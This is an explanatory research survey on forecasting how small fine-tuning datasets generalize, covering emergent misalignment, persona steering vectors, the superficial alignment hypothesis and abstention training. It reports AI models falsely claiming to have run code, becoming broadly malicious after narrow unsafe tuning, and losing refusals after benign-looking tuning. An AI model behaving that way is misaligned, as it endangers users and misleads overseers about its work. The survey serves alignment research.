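# Predicting how far a few behavioral demonstrations generalize through existing representations

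## What is being predicted

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that it predicts a body of text that may run to trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset, either to turn a base model into an assistant or to change an existing assistant. This dataset usually covers only a few topics, but training on it sometimes changes the model's behavior on many others.

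In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned assistant models on medical questions paired with dangerous answers, using 2,048 pairs in the standard run. In one pair, a methamphetamine user asks how to prepare for withdrawal, and the answer is that the symptoms are often mild and medical advice is unnecessary. As expected, the tuned models gave unsafe medical advice. They also gave unsafe advice on home repairs, a topic absent from the training data.

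Each of those pairs is a demonstration, made up of a prompt *x* and the response *y* that the model should imitate. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights θ to make the demonstrated responses more probable, by minimizing the average of −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) over the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are all medical, no term in that average concerns home repairs, so any change in the model's answers about home repairs is a by-product of fitting the medical answers.

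Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while *B* and *A* together have about 131,000 at rank *r* = 16. Unsafe advice spread beyond medicine under both methods.

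### Activations, features and steering

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The pattern of activations for a given text is the model's representation of that text. A feature is a property that the representation encodes, often as a direction. The further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

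In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found such a direction by prompting a model to continue stories about a malicious character and about a harmless one, averaging the activations over each set of continuations, and taking the difference between the two averages. They then added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations as it wrote, which is called steering. Steering doesn't change the weights, so if it makes the model's answers crueler, the direction has some causal role in cruelty.

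They applied the method to pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from these early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. The directions changed over time, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 would mean the same direction). The "evil" direction reached full strength early, while the humor direction still barely worked at the end of pretraining. Still, the model has representations of some of the traits that a fine-tuning dataset might bring out, and has them long before anyone fine-tunes it.

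Subtraction works only for a trait the researcher has thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without being given a trait, and researchers work out afterwards what each one stands for. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million of these directions, called features, for OpenAI's GPT-4o. One feature was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and steering toward it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers.

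### Does fine-tuning select or build?

One account of fine-tuning is that it selects a behavior the model can already produce and makes it common. The other is that it builds something the model lacked. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call these elicitation and creation. The difference matters for forecasting because a forecaster can look for the candidate behaviors in the untuned model if fine-tuning selects among them, but may have nothing to look at yet if it builds something new.

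Li and Liu describe selection as reweighting. Let *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*) be the untuned model's probability of response *y* to prompt *x*. After an ideal reweighting the new distribution is

*q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*) · exp(−*E*(*x*,*y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where the "energy" *E* is low for responses that the training signal favors, β sets how closely the new distribution must stay to the old one, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Because *p*<sub>0</sub> multiplies everything, a rare response can become common but a response of probability zero stays at zero. In practice language models give almost every string some tiny probability, which would make all fine-tuning count as selection. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search, and they call this set its accessible support. The supervised method does not settle the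 matter by itself: demonstrations written by a stronger model can transmit behavior that the weaker one would never have reached.

The most direct way to test whether a model already had a behavior is to sample it many times before fine-tuning. If the behavior appears even rarely, fine-tuning that makes it frequent has selected something the model could already do. Not finding the behavior is much weaker evidence that it was absent. A behavior that occurs on average once in a thousand responses has a 37% chance of not appearing in a thousand samples, and some behaviors occur only after prompts that nobody thought to try. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent ability and a missing one can look identical before fine-tuning.

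Their own proposal is to look at how much a model must absorb from the data. Suppose a learner is choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules. An example that fits only one rule removes all 10 bits of uncertainty. A pretrained model that already contains the right behavior may be in that position, where the demonstration only has to pick it out. Now suppose the task consists of 100 separate concepts and the learner must see each at least once. If examples arrive at random, that takes about 520 of them on average. Donoway and colleagues offer these toy models only as illustrations, but the experiments in *Bits That Count* agree with them. Across tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training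 only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

Those results concern abilities. The closest test for behaviors is *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which compared fine-tuning a random fraction of the trainable parameters with fine-tuning all of them. Its main natural example was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that on certain prompts falsely claims to have run code. Other researchers had searched extensively and found such prompts, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the parameters on examples of false claims brought the behavior to 0.64 of its level under full training. The same ratio was 0.00 for anger and for drug recommendations.

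The method works only within a limited range, since the model learns nothing with too few parameters and everything with too many. It also missed a planted habit of leaving tasks unfinished, which even the model with the habit was slow to learn using 5% of its parameters. It distinguishes models by tendency more than by ability, since a model that never lashes out at users may well be able to write an angry reply on request. Whether such behavior is "already present" is probably a matter of degree.

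Even if selection correctly explains the medical case, we can't predict from that alone how the model will answer questions about home repairs. The same demonstrations fit a habit of giving bad medical advice, a habit of giving bad advice in general, and the character of someone who wishes people harm. These three would lead to different behavior on other topics.

### Breadth

Measuring the spread requires a behavior that is recognizable across topics. Mukherjee and colleagues use "persona" to mean a consistent pattern of behavior with a short description, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic" (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). They sample the model's responses to a set of prompts and have another language model judge whether each response shows the persona. The elicitation rate is the share of responses that do. Prompts are in-domain if the demonstrations cover their topics and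 out-of-domain otherwise.

Breadth is how strongly a trained behavior appears out of domain, compared with how strongly the model learned it in domain. The out-of-domain rate alone is not enough to measure breadth, as three invented training runs show. Suppose the untuned model gives unsafe answers about 1% of the time both in and out of domain.

| Run | Unsafe medical answers (in-domain) | Unsafe home-repair answers (out-of-domain) |
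|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 10% |

Runs B and C produce equally many unsafe home-repair answers, but breadth is low in B and higher in C. In run B the model learned the behavior thoroughly but showed it mostly in medicine. In run C it learned the behavior only weakly, and its rate of unsafe answers in home repair was half its rate in medicine. The ratio of these two rates is enough to show the difference here, but it is a crude measure because no rate can exceed 100%. It is safer to compare runs with the same in-domain rate, such as A and B.

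Elicitation rates also carry sampling error, which limits how precisely any forecast can be checked. The smallest test set in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues had 85 prompts about social advice. With one response per prompt, a measured rate of 20% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±8.5 percentage points.

### How many is "a few"?

In the literature, "few" and "small" can mean anything from ten or fewer demonstrations to several thousand. At the low end, *Bits That Count* finds that a single example can be enough to elicit an ability. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model became broadly malicious after training on insecure code, and 120 examples of secure code brought it back to normal. One thousand is a common size, partly because the best-known test of the superficial alignment hypothesis used that many. The hypothesis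 is that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. Mukherjee and colleagues used between 2,048 and 6,144 demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues used 6,000 for each topic.

All of these demonstration sets are tiny compared with pretraining. If 6,000 demonstrations average 200 tokens each, they total 1.2 million tokens, or about a millionth of one trillion pretraining tokens. But a result from 6,000 examples is little help in predicting the effect of ten, so the two ends of the range need separate evidence.

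### The forecasting problem

The problem is to take a model, a dataset of demonstrations and a behavior, and estimate before fine-tuning what the model's out-of-domain elicitation rate will be afterward. In this literature, "before training" means before fine-tuning, when pretraining is already finished. The forecaster also needs the training recipe, because the effect of a dataset depends on settings such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate from 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup>, and at the bottom of such a range even the most harmful dataset barely changes the model.

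In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues predict a yes-or-no outcome. Their forecaster takes a model, a dataset and a failure mode such as deception, and returns the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will raise the rate of that failure significantly and by more than harmless fine-tuning would. A yes-or-no outcome is easier to score than a predicted rate, but it doesn't distinguish a five-point rise from a fifty-point rise if both pass the threshold.

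A forecaster may draw on three kinds of evidence:

- the text of the demonstrations;
- the untuned model, including its activations, its current rate of the behavior, and its responses when someone steers it or puts demonstrations in its prompt;
- the results of other fine-tuning runs, such as weaker models tuned on the same dataset.

The prediction cannot use measurements from the tuned model or a partly tuned one. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) draws this line between static predictors, which are available before fine-tuning, and dynamic ones, such as the first part of the loss curve. Dynamic predictors can save computing time, but they are available only after training has begun. The partial fine-tuning of Kane and colleagues is likewise a low-compute trial run rather than a forecast.

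Researchers often use "predict" for explanations found after fine-tuning as well as for forecasts made before it. Wang and colleagues write that their toxic-persona feature can predict whether a model will be broadly misaligned, but they measure how much more active the feature becomes after fine-tuning. This is an explanation found afterwards, because it requires the tuned model. It is still useful as an early warning, since the feature's activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and their behavioral test still found nothing. The relationship that Mukherjee and colleagues report also requires a tuned model, because it estimates the model's out-of-domain rate from its in-domain rate. Such explanations can lead to forecasts later. Researchers can identify a feature in earlier runs and then measure how a new dataset activates it in an untuned model, using only permitted evidence.

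### Scoring a forecast

Three statistics recur in this work. One is correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), which follows the rules above, compares how easily a simple linear readout can recover a type of fact from an untuned model's activations with how well new knowledge built on those facts generalizes after fine-tuning. In one small model the correlation was about 0.93. Forecasts can correlate perfectly with outcomes and still be inaccurate, for example if every forecast is exactly 20 points too high.

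R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For a straight line scored on the data used to fit it, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.93 gives an R² of about 0.86. R² is usually lower on new data and can fall below zero, so a forecast needs testing on models or datasets not used in the fit.

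AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to yes-or-no outcomes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the behavior appeared received a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Plain accuracy would mislead here because only about 22% of cases in the test set of Chen and colleagues were positive, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would be right about 78% of the time. But AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked. Halving every probability leaves it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not show that the behavior appears in 30% of the cases to which a forecaster assigns 30%.

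## Turning a base model into an assistant with a thousand examples

Given the text "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", since a list of requests is a plausible piece of text. Developers can turn a base model into an assistant with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of an instruction and a good response. The training has to generalize to instructions that resemble none of the pairs. By 2023, some instruction-tuning datasets contained millions of examples. Companies also used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward responses that people prefer.

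*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, without RLHF. Of these, 750 were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 200 were written by the researchers, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts ranged widely, while the responses mostly kept to the style of a helpful assistant. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens.

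For each of 300 test prompts, crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and picked the better one or declared a tie. LIMA won or tied 43% of the comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 58% with Google's Bard, all in their April 2023 versions. It won or tied 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Workers preferred GPT-4's response in the remaining 57% of its comparisons with LIMA. LIMA was worse than the best assistants of the time, but much closer to them than one would expect after training on 1,000 examples. It also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

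The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found 50% excellent and 12% failures. The training set contained examples similar in format to 43 of those prompts. On 20 prompts without similar examples, such as a request for a stand-up routine, 45% of responses were excellent and 20% failed. Twenty prompts are too few to rule out a moderate drop in quality, but the assistant behavior clearly extended to formats outside the training data.

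### Behaviors taught with 6, 13 and 30 examples

Some of LIMA's results show how a handful of demonstrations can change a single behavior. None of the 1,000 examples had more than one exchange between user and assistant. The model could still converse to some extent, but in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 multi-turn dialogues, retrained from the base model, and repeated the conversations. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Overall, seven of the ten conversations were significantly better and three were tied.

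Six examples with structural requirements, such as a product page with named sections, had a similar effect. The model could not reliably follow a given outline without them, but after training on them it wrote a marketing plan with the five parts the prompt asked for, even though the training data contained no marketing plans. This evidence comes from only a few test questions.

The safety result is less encouraging. The training set included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, with responses that fully or partly refused and explained why. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts (80%), but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user planned to slip something into a neighbor's dog's food to keep it quiet at night, the model gave advice on using Benadryl.

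All of these samples are small. With 6 safe answers out of 10, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 31% to 83%. The change in conversation is too large to be chance, although the researchers labeled the turns themselves and turns within one conversation are not independent. The safety result also has no control, and a model trained on only the other 987 examples might have refused just as often.

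Later evidence suggests that the 13 refusals had little effect. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested LLaMA-2 models tuned in LIMA's way on AdvBench, a set of harmful questions. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 84% of them, compared with 66% for the untuned base model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the rates were 82% with tuning and 80% without. These models were smaller than LIMA's and faced different questions, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, 13 refusals apparently did not make models refuse in general, even though 30 dialogues were enough to make a model converse well on new topics. The difference in the number of examples is too small to explain this by itself.

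### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 6. They varied one property at a time:

- **Diversity.** They compared 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, with varied questions, to 2,000 wikiHow examples, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. The two sites differ in other ways too, as the researchers acknowledge.
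- **Quality.** Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by 0.5 points over unfiltered answers.
- **Quantity.** Enlarging the filtered set up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

The finding on quantity depends heavily on how one measures improvement. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy 46.5%. They then used GPT-4o to judge which answers were better, following LIMA's judging instructions. GPT-4o rated the LIMA copy's answers better in 84.4% of cases and the math copy's in 0.24%.

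The judge in that test was a model, but *LIMA* reports that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with one another. Preference was less misleading on questions that require combining two facts, where the copy trained for the task was both more accurate and more often preferred. But a preference score, such as the 43% against GPT-4, can stop rising while accuracy still has much room to improve.

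### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training that makes it an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If both claims are true, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. LIMA confirmed that prediction, but other accounts of fine-tuning could lead to the same prediction, so the result supports the hypothesis without establishing it. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes the view as dominant.

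Raghavendra and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of math, coding, instruction following or multi-step question answering. Performance *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law, *P* ∝ *D*<sup>1/*b*</sup>. If *b* were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the power law must eventually fail, but performance kept rising throughout the range they tested.

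They also sorted the errors of Llama-3 models trained on different amounts of data by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, which fits the hypothesis. Reasoning errors kept falling with more data, so the models were learning something other than format from the later examples.

In another experiment, the researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff and wrote questions that required a further step of reasoning from each event. After training on the events, the base model answered 37% of the questions correctly. A copy that had first learned multi-step question answering, from data with no recent news, answered 55%. When the researchers put the event in the prompt instead, the scores were 34% and 71%. The words "almost entirely" in the hypothesis allow for some learning after pretraining. But the hypothesis does not obviously allow for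 training on old facts to make a model so much better at using new ones, unless the base model already had that ability and rarely used it.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the superficial part directly. The last layer of a language model multiplies the final activations *h* by a matrix *W* to score every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the rest of a base model and trained a correction to *W* so that the model's next-token probabilities matched the finished assistant's as closely as possible. The correction can change which tokens the model favors for a given *h*, but not how the earlier layers process the text. They called whatever the correction captured "superficial knowledge."

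For LLaMA-2, the correction reproduced all of the assistant's improvement on harmful and toxic prompts, cutting the rate of harmful answers to zero, as in the real assistant. It reproduced 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, and 58% of the improvement on grade-school math. In one math example, the correction led the base model to lay out a bakery bill step by step, as the assistant did, but the model still added $204, $160 and $330 incorrectly, getting $894 instead of $694.

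The base model and the assistant differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, and the correction removed nearly all of that difference. Safe behavior may therefore be easy both to add and to remove. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the LLaMA-2 assistant on a benign-looking dataset meant to shift its identity, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 96%. A similar correction they had extracted beforehand lowered the rate to 8%.

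### Task complexity

Part of this dispute is about words. "Knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no agreed definitions, and nobody had specified how few examples count as few. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a quantity. A task *T* consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is

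*C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | θ) = min { len(*P*) : score<sub>*T*</sub>(*P*<sub>θ</sub>) ≥ δ },

where *P*<sub>θ</sub> is a computer program that can use the model, and len(*P*) is the program's length in bits. In words, it is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target performance with the model's help. Without the model, the same definition gives *C*(*T*<sub>δ</sub>), which for solving math problems stated in English is presumably enormous. The reformulated hypothesis is that there are many complex tasks of practical interest for which a pretrained model makes a short program sufficient.

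The definition puts three ways of adapting a model on one scale, since each amounts to a program that someone could write down:

- **Data.** The program contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. It stores the examples in compressed form, using the model itself to compress them. Text to which the model assigns probability *p* takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a token with probability one half costs one bit and a token with probability one in a thousand costs ten. Examples that the model already considers likely are cheap.
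- **Adapters.** The program contains a set of trained LoRA weights and adds them to the model. At 16 bits per number, a rank-16 correction to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 262 kilobytes. A variant of LoRA reduces this by learning how many ranks and how much precision each matrix needs.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt, such as a few worked examples, and places it before each question. The weights stay as they are.

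The Python script that runs all this counts toward the length, but standard software libraries do not. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many programs of each kind on three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, and kept the shortest for each level of performance. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest.

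| Pretrained model and task | Performance reached | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, grade-school math | 72.2% correct | 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) |
| Olmo3 32B, grade-school math | 78.4% correct | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo3 7B, English to French | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 | 3,992 bits (about 500 bytes) |
| All three models, instruction following | the highest each model reached | just over 10 million bits (about 1.25 megabytes) |

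BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation. Before adaptation, the three models got at most 29.6% of the math problems right. In the first row, the script alone takes up at least 2,832 of the 4,358 bits, which leaves less than 200 bytes, about the length of two sentences, for anything specific to math. Going from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program almost 300 times as long.

The same measurement on later checkpoints shows the effect of the developer's own post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best math performance and 25 million for instruction following. The smaller SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, for its best math result. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly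 any further gain, and the best performance was higher too. In this sense, post-training shortens the program needed to reach good performance that pretraining already made possible. Part of this reduction may be because the developers of both models included training data for these two benchmarks in post-training.

### Whether the reformulation answers the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the hypothesis requires only that a short program reach high performance, not that performance level off after a few examples. On this view, even higher performance may require a far longer program, and the power law describes how much more each further gain needs. The reply is fair, and their own math results have the same shape. But they decline to say how short the program must be or how high the performance, because they see no principled threshold. Without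 one, no single measurement could refute the hypothesis.

The method's limits also make it easier to confirm that a task needs little information beyond the model than to refute it. No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so every measured length is an upper bound. Finding a short program confirms that the task needs little added information, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has searched hard enough. The complexity of a task without any model is even harder to estimate, so the claim that these tasks are complex to begin with rests on plausibility.

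They reply to Chen and colleagues that the last layer is an arbitrary place to look. A correction confined to that layer performs worse than other programs of similar length. It is also large, since the full matrix for LLaMA-2 7B has about 131 million entries, which would take 262 megabytes at 16 bits each. So the 58% on math does not show that the rest requires a lot of new information, since a short program of another kind might supply it. They answer the claim about how much new information is needed, but they don't address the bakery example, where changing the wording was not enough to get the sum right.

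The reformulation therefore keeps the original hypothesis's claim that pretraining supplies most of what a task requires. It drops the claim that the rest is format, which the critics' best evidence counted against.

A task that a short program can solve may still take many demonstrations to learn, because the measured length covers only the finished program, not the search that produced it. The math adapters came from training on a set of 395,000 examples, and a developer with only 50 examples might never find an equally good adapter of the same size. Low task complexity means that little information is needed, but a particular small dataset may not contain that information.

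### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Competition mathematics looked like a hard case for the hypothesis because it requires long chains of correct steps, not just a suitable tone. In early 2025, two groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that was already instruction-tuned, on about a thousand problems with long solutions. Both tested their models on the 30 problems of AIME24, a 2024 American mathematics competition.

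*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples and raised the score from 16.5% to 57.1%. Scores also rose on graduate-level science questions, from 48.0% to 66.7%, and on exams in Chinese, although the training data had no Chinese problems. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 examples with reasoning written by a Google model and raised the score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Appending "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop made it reason for longer and raised the score to 56.7%. Both papers started from the same model, yet their starting scores differ by the equivalent of three problems, so small differences on this test mean little.

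Both groups concluded that the model could already reason and that the examples activated the ability. The best evidence is in *LIMO*, where Ye and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and architecture as the newer model, but its pretraining included less high-quality mathematical data, and it reached 10.0% on AIME24. The two models may also differ in their instruction tuning, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap, but the examples depended on something already in the newer model. Smaller models may lack it too, since *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which models of 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning examples.

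*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the s1 result that no post-training can elicit a capability the model did not acquire in pretraining. The s1 experiment doesn't establish this, because it started from a model that had already been post-trained, and the solutions written by a stronger model may have taught that model something new.

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied which AIME24 problems such training makes solvable. They sorted the problems into four difficulty levels. On the medium level, the model averaged about 10% before training and about 90% after training on 500 to 1,000 long solutions in the style of DeepSeek's R1 model. Whether the solutions were all geometry, all algebra or a mixture made no difference. Shorter solutions, or ones in the style of a Google model, worked less well.

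On hard problems, the models tuned on small datasets scored about 25%. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of examples and leveled off at about 65%, and no model did well on the few hardest problems. The 90% figure is partly circular, because Sun and colleagues defined the difficulty levels by which problems different models solved, and those models included s1 and LIMO models. The finding that topic made little difference is not circular in this way.

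They also found that, given several attempts at each problem, models tuned on small datasets could solve as many AIME24 problems as R1, but much less reliably. This is consistent with the idea that the examples select a way of working the model is already capable of, while reliability takes more training.

The groups disagree about how much the choice of examples matters. In *s1*, training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave 36.7% on AIME24, against 50.0% for the curated set. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one more problem solved than with the curated set. Sun and colleagues found a difference of only about one percentage point between a random set and one built to resemble the test. The source of the solutions may explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues drew at random from R1 solutions with correct answers, so even their random set had the style that worked. About half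 the solutions in s1's curated set were wrong, and the model still learned from them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the structure and quality of the examples matter more than their number, and that fewer than 1,000 are often enough.

### Assistant behavior from poems and recipes

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose examples of the behavior they wanted. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed more and more of that guidance in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They first trained base models on LIMA's responses without the instructions. An automated judge compared these models' answers with those of an ordinary LIMA-tuned model, and a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B trained on responses alone won 43.3% of comparisons, while the untuned base model won 2.4%.

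The link between instruction and response must therefore have come from pretraining. To check this, they measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a response meant for a different instruction. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%. The base model already ranked the right response higher in most cases, but it gave both responses too little probability to produce either.

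Next they trained each model on a single narrow task. One dataset consisted of titles and poems, another of short requests and Python code, and others of math problems, recipes or chess games. They then gave the models general instructions.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
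| Math word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on poems answered in prose when asked how the US states got their names. The model trained on recipes began its answer with a hyphen, as every recipe in its data did, and then listed states. The math model used the notation of its training data on problems that looked like math. On most other instructions, the only sign of its training was that it ended its answers with four hash marks and a number. Only the chess model answered almost everything with a chess game. The researchers suspect this happened because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves, but they offered that explanation after seeing the result.

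Developers now often mix instruction data into pretraining, which may explain the pattern because the base models would have seen this behavior before. However, OLMo showed the same pattern even though its developers did not intentionally include instruction data.

Hewitt and colleagues also wrote an adapter by hand, without any training. It multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by those from three rules: make ending the response steadily more likely as it gets longer, change the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, and penalize repetition. This is the reweighting that Li and Liu describe, applied token by token. Llama-2-7B with the three rules won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than after any of the narrow trainings. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. Even with all three, the responses were far worse than a properly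 tuned model's, but training on many unrelated datasets could produce a change this simple by accident.

### What a forecaster can use

This work supports some forecasts, all of them about performance on the task the examples demonstrate. If a base model already does a task occasionally, or does it well with a good prompt, a small dataset will probably make it do the task routinely. The ranking of models is also fairly predictable. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, the base model that was better at a task before fine-tuning stayed better at every dataset size. A developer could also use their power law to predict the performance of a larger run from a few small ones.

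The score in the definition of task complexity covers only one task, so it doesn't measure effects on other behaviors. If two programs of equal length both reach 75% on math, the definition counts them as equally good, even if one leaves the model's answers to harmful requests unchanged and the other makes them worse.

The 571 poems are the clearest example of the difficulty. They demonstrated at least two behaviors, responding to a request and writing in verse. The trained model responded to requests on nearly every topic but kept verse for requests for poems. Someone who knew only that base models are close to following instructions might have predicted the first result, but the same reasoning would have failed for chess. The most likely explanation for such differences involves the features that the demonstrations share with other prompts. A count of bits does not include that information,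 because it gives one number for the whole dataset, and the forecaster needs a separate estimate for each behavior.

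## Teaching a model to say it does not know

Researchers can more easily study which features demonstrations share with other prompts when they know in advance which property should decide the response. In abstention training, that property is whether the model knows the answer. This form of supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to answer a question when it knows the answer and to reply "I don't know" when it doesn't. The right response to "Where is Benedict located?" depends on what a particular model learned in pretraining, so a demonstration that suits one model may be wrong for another.

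### How abstention training works

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used the following procedure on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google:

1. Ask the model each question many times. A base model needs to see the format, so each prompt began with four solved examples. With ten different sets of examples and 17 answers for each set, the researchers collected 170 answers per question.
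2. Sort the questions. A question counted as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which happened for 36% of them. The rest counted as known to some degree.
3. Replace the correct answer to each unknown question with "I don't know", and keep the correct answers to the known ones.
4. Fine-tune the model on both groups together.
5. Ask new questions, and measure how many the model answers and how many of those answers are right.

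The sorting worked fairly well. After fine-tuning, models still got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

Memorizing which training questions go with "I don't know" doesn't help the model on new test questions. Suppose half of the demonstrations are labeled "I don't know", and nothing in the model's activations differs between questions it can and can't answer. The training loss is then lowest when the model gives "I don't know" a probability of one half for every question. It would abstain at random, and the answers it gave would be no more accurate than before. To do better, fine-tuning needs some property of the activations that already differs between known and unknown questions. A few thousand demonstrations can connect that property to the words "I don't know", but they can't list everything else the model learned in pretraining.

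Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on a dataset in which half of the questions were unknown to it. They tested the model at early stopping, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, and again at convergence, when it had fitted every training example.

| | Early stopping | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Without relabeling: accuracy | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| With relabeling: share of questions answered | 58.7% | 55.6% |
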